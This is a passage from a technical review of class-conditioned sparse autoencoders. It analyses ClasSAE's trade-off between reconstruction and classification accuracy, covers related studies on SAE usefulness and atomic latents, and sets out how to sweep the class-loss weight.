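| ClasSAE, soft-gradient | 380 | 0.934 | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE, hard | 378 | 0.910 | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE, L1 | 444 | 0.864 | 79.9% |

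The version with shuffled labels is the right baseline for the soft-gradient variant, because the two differ only in their labels. Replacing shuffled labels with real ones lowers FVE from 0.977 to 0.934, so the unexplained variance almost triples, from 2.3% to 6.6%. The closest baseline for the hard variant is BatchTopK, which leaves 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.0% for the hard variant.

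The L1 variant has the best accuracy and the worst reconstruction, but its numbers don't isolate the effect of the labels. Its L0 is 28% higher than the label-free L1 SAE's, even though Stępień and colleagues gave it an L1 coefficient twice as large. The additional active latents should help reconstruction, so at equal L0 the labels might worsen reconstruction more than the table suggests. The larger coefficient biases the comparison in the other direction, since it probably increases shrinkage, which lowers FVE without removing information from the code.

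This comparison of FVE and accuracy leaves out the L1 variant of ClasSAE because its L0 is higher. Among the remaining SAEs, JumpReLU, soft-gradient ClasSAE and hard ClasSAE form the frontier, meaning that no other SAE beats any of them on one measure while at least matching it on the other. The label-free L1 SAE isn't on the frontier because hard ClasSAE beats it on both measures, though with 9% more active latents.

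Stępień and colleagues note that the L1 SAE classifies slightly better than soft-gradient ClasSAE but reconstructs worse, which they take as evidence that reconstruction and class separation compete at some point. Their three ClasSAE variants fit this pattern, with accuracy rising as FVE falls. The label-free SAEs don't fit it, since TopK and BatchTopK have almost the same FVE but accuracies of 61.1% and 0.2%, and JumpReLU beats TopK on both measures.

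The accuracy column also favors ClasSAE, because its loss trains almost the same score that the prediction rule uses.

### Why 0.2% doesn't mean an empty code

BatchTopK's 0.2% accuracy is barely above chance (0.1% for 1,000 classes), but its code still contains information about the class. In the TPP test, removing 20 latents from the same kind of SAE badly degraded probes for individual classes, which would be impossible if the latents held no class information.

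The algebra of the decoder leads to the same conclusion. A linear classifier with weights U on the reconstruction computes

Uĥ = (U W_dec) z + U b′

which is also a linear classifier on the code, with weights U W_dec. The best linear head on the code can therefore fit the training data at least as well as the best linear classifier on the reconstruction. BatchTopK's reconstruction keeps 97.3% of the variance. If these embeddings behave like those of Zaigrajew and colleagues, a probe would give the same prediction on well over 90% of the reconstructions.

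The fault is probably in the prediction rule. Stępień and colleagues report a margin of −0.148 for BatchTopK. They describe the margin as the gap between the two highest class scores, but that gap can't be negative, so the margin is presumably the correct class's score minus the highest wrong score. If so, some wrong class usually scores well above the correct one. If the same few classes score highest for almost every photograph, accuracy will be near chance no matter how much class information the code contains. A trained head could correct this by lowering those classes' biases, but the fixed rule has no biases.

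Trained probes on other label-free SAEs are far more accurate. In a 100-class task, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* found that probes were 84.87% accurate on the latents of one SAE for CLIP embeddings and 86.93% accurate on the embeddings themselves.

### A ceiling for ClasSAE's accuracy

ClasSAE's best variant reaches 79.9%, four points below a linear probe on the original embeddings. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) reports 83.90% for such a probe on ImageNet with the same version of CLIP. CLIP reaches 72.90% without any training on ImageNet, by comparing photographs with class names, and ClasSAE's soft-gradient variant is only about two points above that.

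The ceiling is approximate because the probe uses CLIP's features before their final projection, while the 768 numbers that ClasSAE receives appear to come after it. But Gong and colleagues' own method reaches similar accuracy with the projected embeddings.

Their method first trains a label-free SAE to find candidate concepts. A multimodal language model names each concept from the images that activate it most and scores how useful it is for the task. An algorithm then picks concepts whose text embeddings together reconstruct the image embeddings well. Finally, the method approximates each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings, discards the remainder, and trains a linear classifier on the result. This classifier reaches 84.48% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly more than the probe.

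Gong and colleagues report an average accuracy of 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for the probe. The largest shortfall is 1.8 points, on photographs of skin tumors. A classifier trained on sparse descriptions of images can therefore be nearly as accurate as the probe.

ClasSAE's four-point gap may come from its prediction rule, from class information missing in the code, or from both. Training a classification head on the code would help separate these causes. Stępień and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the reconstructions for their test of forgetting, but they report only how much its accuracy dropped after an edit, and we would need its accuracy before the edit.

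### Putting an SAE inside a working decoder

So far the reconstruction has replaced the activation only in tests. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) made an SAE a working part of a model that predicts what a mouse sees from recordings of its visual cortex. The model's backbone, a transformer called POYO+, had already been trained on the task. The mouse watches moving stripes, and the model predicts their direction from eight options and their temporal frequency (the rate at which they pass) from five.

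Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 192 latents on the 64 activations before the output layer, without using labels. They then placed the SAE between those activations and the output layer, so that every prediction depended on the reconstruction.

Accuracy fell from about 45% to just over 40% for both direction and frequency. For running speed, which the model also predicts, R² (the share of variance that the predictions explain) fell from about 0.57 to about 0.52. Freeman and colleagues describe the performance as preserved, which seems generous. Chance is 12.5% for direction and 20% for frequency, so a loss of five points would remove about 15% of the model's advantage over chance for direction and 20% for frequency.

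In return, the latents are more selective. A typical SAE latent responds to 40% of the combinations of direction and frequency, compared with 90% for a typical original activation. Some latents also track the genetic type of the recorded cells, which POYO+ was not trained to predict. Zeroing the latents linked to one type lowered the accuracy of a classifier for that type from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not affect accuracy for another type.

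The study gives accuracy before and after but no recovery accuracy. More than half of the original predictions were wrong, and many of these could have changed to a different wrong answer without affecting accuracy, so the share of changed predictions might be well above five percent. Someone who only wants to interpret POYO+ can avoid the accuracy loss by reading the latents while the model continues to use its original activations.

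Freeman and colleagues also varied k between 5 and 30. The setting they judged best, k = 20, explained 88.5% of the variance in the activations. The sweep shows how much sparsity worsens reconstruction and could serve as a baseline for a class-conditioned SAE on the same model.

### Interpretable latents aren't always useful ones

An SAE could reconstruct and classify well but still have latents that nobody understands, so interpretability needs to be measured separately from FVE and accuracy. A large comparison of label-free SAEs suggests that usefulness also needs its own measurement, because it can't be inferred from interpretability.

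Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a latent and then predict from the description which new texts activate it. They measured usefulness by amplifying a latent while the model the SAE was trained on wrote text, and having a judge score whether the text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

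Kendall's τ between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by usefulness was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. A τ of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, and −1 means they disagree on every pair. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE was also the more useful one in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

The relation between interpretability and usefulness depends on sparsity. At an L0 of about 50, τ was 0.54. It was 0.18 at 160 and 320 and −0.22 at 520, and the last three values do not differ reliably from zero. ClasSAE's L0 of 380 lies in the range where interpretability was a poor predictor of usefulness, but these results come from steering a language model, which is a different task from explaining a classifier.

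Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best by measuring how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next word. Steering scores roughly doubled or more, with the average in Gemma 2 2B, for example, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 on a scale from 0 to 2. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness then disappears, with a τ of −0.069.

That second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selecting latents. Suppose selection raises a very interpretable SAE from 0.2 to 0.4 and a less interpretable one from 0.1 to 0.2. Both gain 100%, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, yet the more interpretable SAE scores higher both before and after selection. To support their claim, they would need to compare interpretability with the scores after selection.

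### Paying for cleaner latents with reconstruction

The clearest published sweep of a joint training loss is in *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026), whose method doesn't use class labels. The method is meant to make latents atomic, so that each stands for a single concept. An earlier study found a latent for Einstein whose dictionary direction was close to a sum of the directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

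Levinson trains a second, much smaller SAE to rebuild the dictionary directions of the first. The first SAE pays a penalty for every direction that the second can rebuild easily:

p_i = e^(−error_i / σ²)

Here error_i is the squared error for direction i. At σ² = 1, the penalty is 0.90 for an error of 0.1 and 0.14 for an error of 2. The coefficient λ weights the average penalty in the loss.

Levinson tried nine combinations of λ and σ² on the language model GPT-2 large. BatchTopK kept L0 at 64 in all of them, so differences in sparsity can't explain the results. In the table, co-occurrence measures how far pairs of latents are from firing independently, and changes are relative to an ordinary SAE.

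| λ | σ² | Change in co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | −3.5% | +1.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | 1 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | 1 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

Levinson chose the third setting, which reduced co-occurrence the most. Its reconstruction error is 9.3% higher than an ordinary SAE's, but the effect on the language model is smaller. Replacing the activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raises GPT-2's prediction loss by 2.5%, while using the new SAE's raises it by 3.1%. The first setting achieves nearly half the reduction in co-occurrence with a fifth of the increase in reconstruction error. The largest λ is worse on both co-occurrence and reconstruction error.

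A separate test measured how well a language model could use a description of each latent to tell real examples of its activity from altered ones. The average score rose modestly, from 0.230 to 0.248 (7.6%), and only 51.6% of the latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE.

The examples are also mixed, since more atomic latents aren't necessarily easier to describe. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", which scored 0.727. The new one replaced it with separate latents for "too hot" and "me too", which scored 0.681 and 0.174.

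### Choosing the weight of the class loss

The same kind of sweep would work for the class-loss weight μ. Researchers would train several SAEs that differ only in μ, including one with μ = 0, and plot FVE against class performance on held-out data. They could then discard any setting that another setting beats on both measures.

In theory, such a sweep should be orderly. Let R be the reconstruction and sparsity part of the loss and C the class part. Suppose training finds the best solution for a small weight μ₁, with losses R₁ and C₁, and for a larger weight μ₂, with losses R₂ and C₂. Each solution is the best for its own weight, so

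R₁ + μ₁C₁ ≤ R₂ + μ₁C₂

R₂ + μ₂C₂ ≤ R₁ + μ₂C₁

Adding the two lines and canceling R₁ and R₂ gives (μ₂ − μ₁)(C₂ − C₁) ≤ 0, so C₂ can't be larger than C₁. The first line then implies that R₂ can't be smaller than R₁. Raising μ can only improve the class loss and worsen the rest of the loss, or leave them unchanged.

If a sweep shows both parts of the loss getting worse on the training data, training has failed to find the best solution for at least one weight. A measure outside the loss can behave differently. Levinson's co-occurrence isn't part of the loss, so it could rise at λ = 1 even if the penalty itself fell. (The second SAE also keeps changing during training, so the argument above applies only loosely there.)

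The sweep needs several closely spaced weights because the SAE may change abruptly as the weight changes. In the cat and dog example from the first section, raising the dog latent lowers the total loss only if μ is above about 1.05. A coarse grid could miss the range where most such changes happen.

A good class-loss weight for one method is a poor guide to the right weight for another. ClasSAE's μ of 0.2 multiplies a loss whose best value differs by only 1 from its value for equal scores. In ClassifSAE, the weight of the reconstruction term falls to zero during training, so the relative weight of the class loss grows without limit. A method like this needs a sweep over the schedule as well as the weight.

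A fair comparison requires equal L0. TopK and BatchTopK largely keep it equal. With an L1 penalty, researchers have to adjust λ for every μ, because the class loss can change how many latents are active. Without this adjustment, L0 can end up unmatched, as in ClasSAE's L1 variant, which has an L0 of 444.

At least one measure of interpretability should be something the loss doesn't train directly. Yang and colleagues report that AlignSAE represents each relation with effectively about one latent, while an ordinary SAE uses hundreds or thousands. But the binding loss trains the assigned latents to behave this way. The paper's formula also counts only the six assigned latents for AlignSAE, so the result can't exceed six, no matter how many free latents carry the same information.

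Coherence scores such as ConceptSim suit this purpose better. For images, *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble one another. It reports the score's mean and median over all latents that fire at least once. Because this excludes dead latents, an SAE with a few good latents and thousands of dead ones could score well, so the share of live latents should be reported too. TPP is also not part of ClasSAE's loss, but it tests how well an edit isolates a class rather than whether a person can understand the latents.

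Published studies vary quite different things:

| Study | What it varies | Class-loss weight |
|---|---|---|
| Levinson | Two penalty settings, nine combinations, equal L0 | No class loss |
| Freeman and colleagues | k, from 5 to 30 | No class loss |
| Wang and colleagues | Design and L0, 90 SAEs | No class loss |
| Le Bail and colleagues | Head and rate penalty on or off, at several SAE sizes | On or off |
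| Yang and colleagues | One loss removed at a time | On or off |
| Stępień and colleagues | Three sparsity variants, real or shuffled labels | One value, 0.2 |

The best weight also depends on what the SAE is for. If its reconstruction will replace h in a working classifier, recovery accuracy should limit the weight. If people will only read the latents, or will use the edit that adds the reconstruction error back, poor reconstruction matters less, although the part of h that the SAE misses remains unexplained.

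We can't tell from ClasSAE's results whether 0.2 was a good weight. A weight of 0.05 might have kept most of the class structure with a much smaller drop in FVE. Each training run takes less than an hour and a half, so testing several weights would take little compute.
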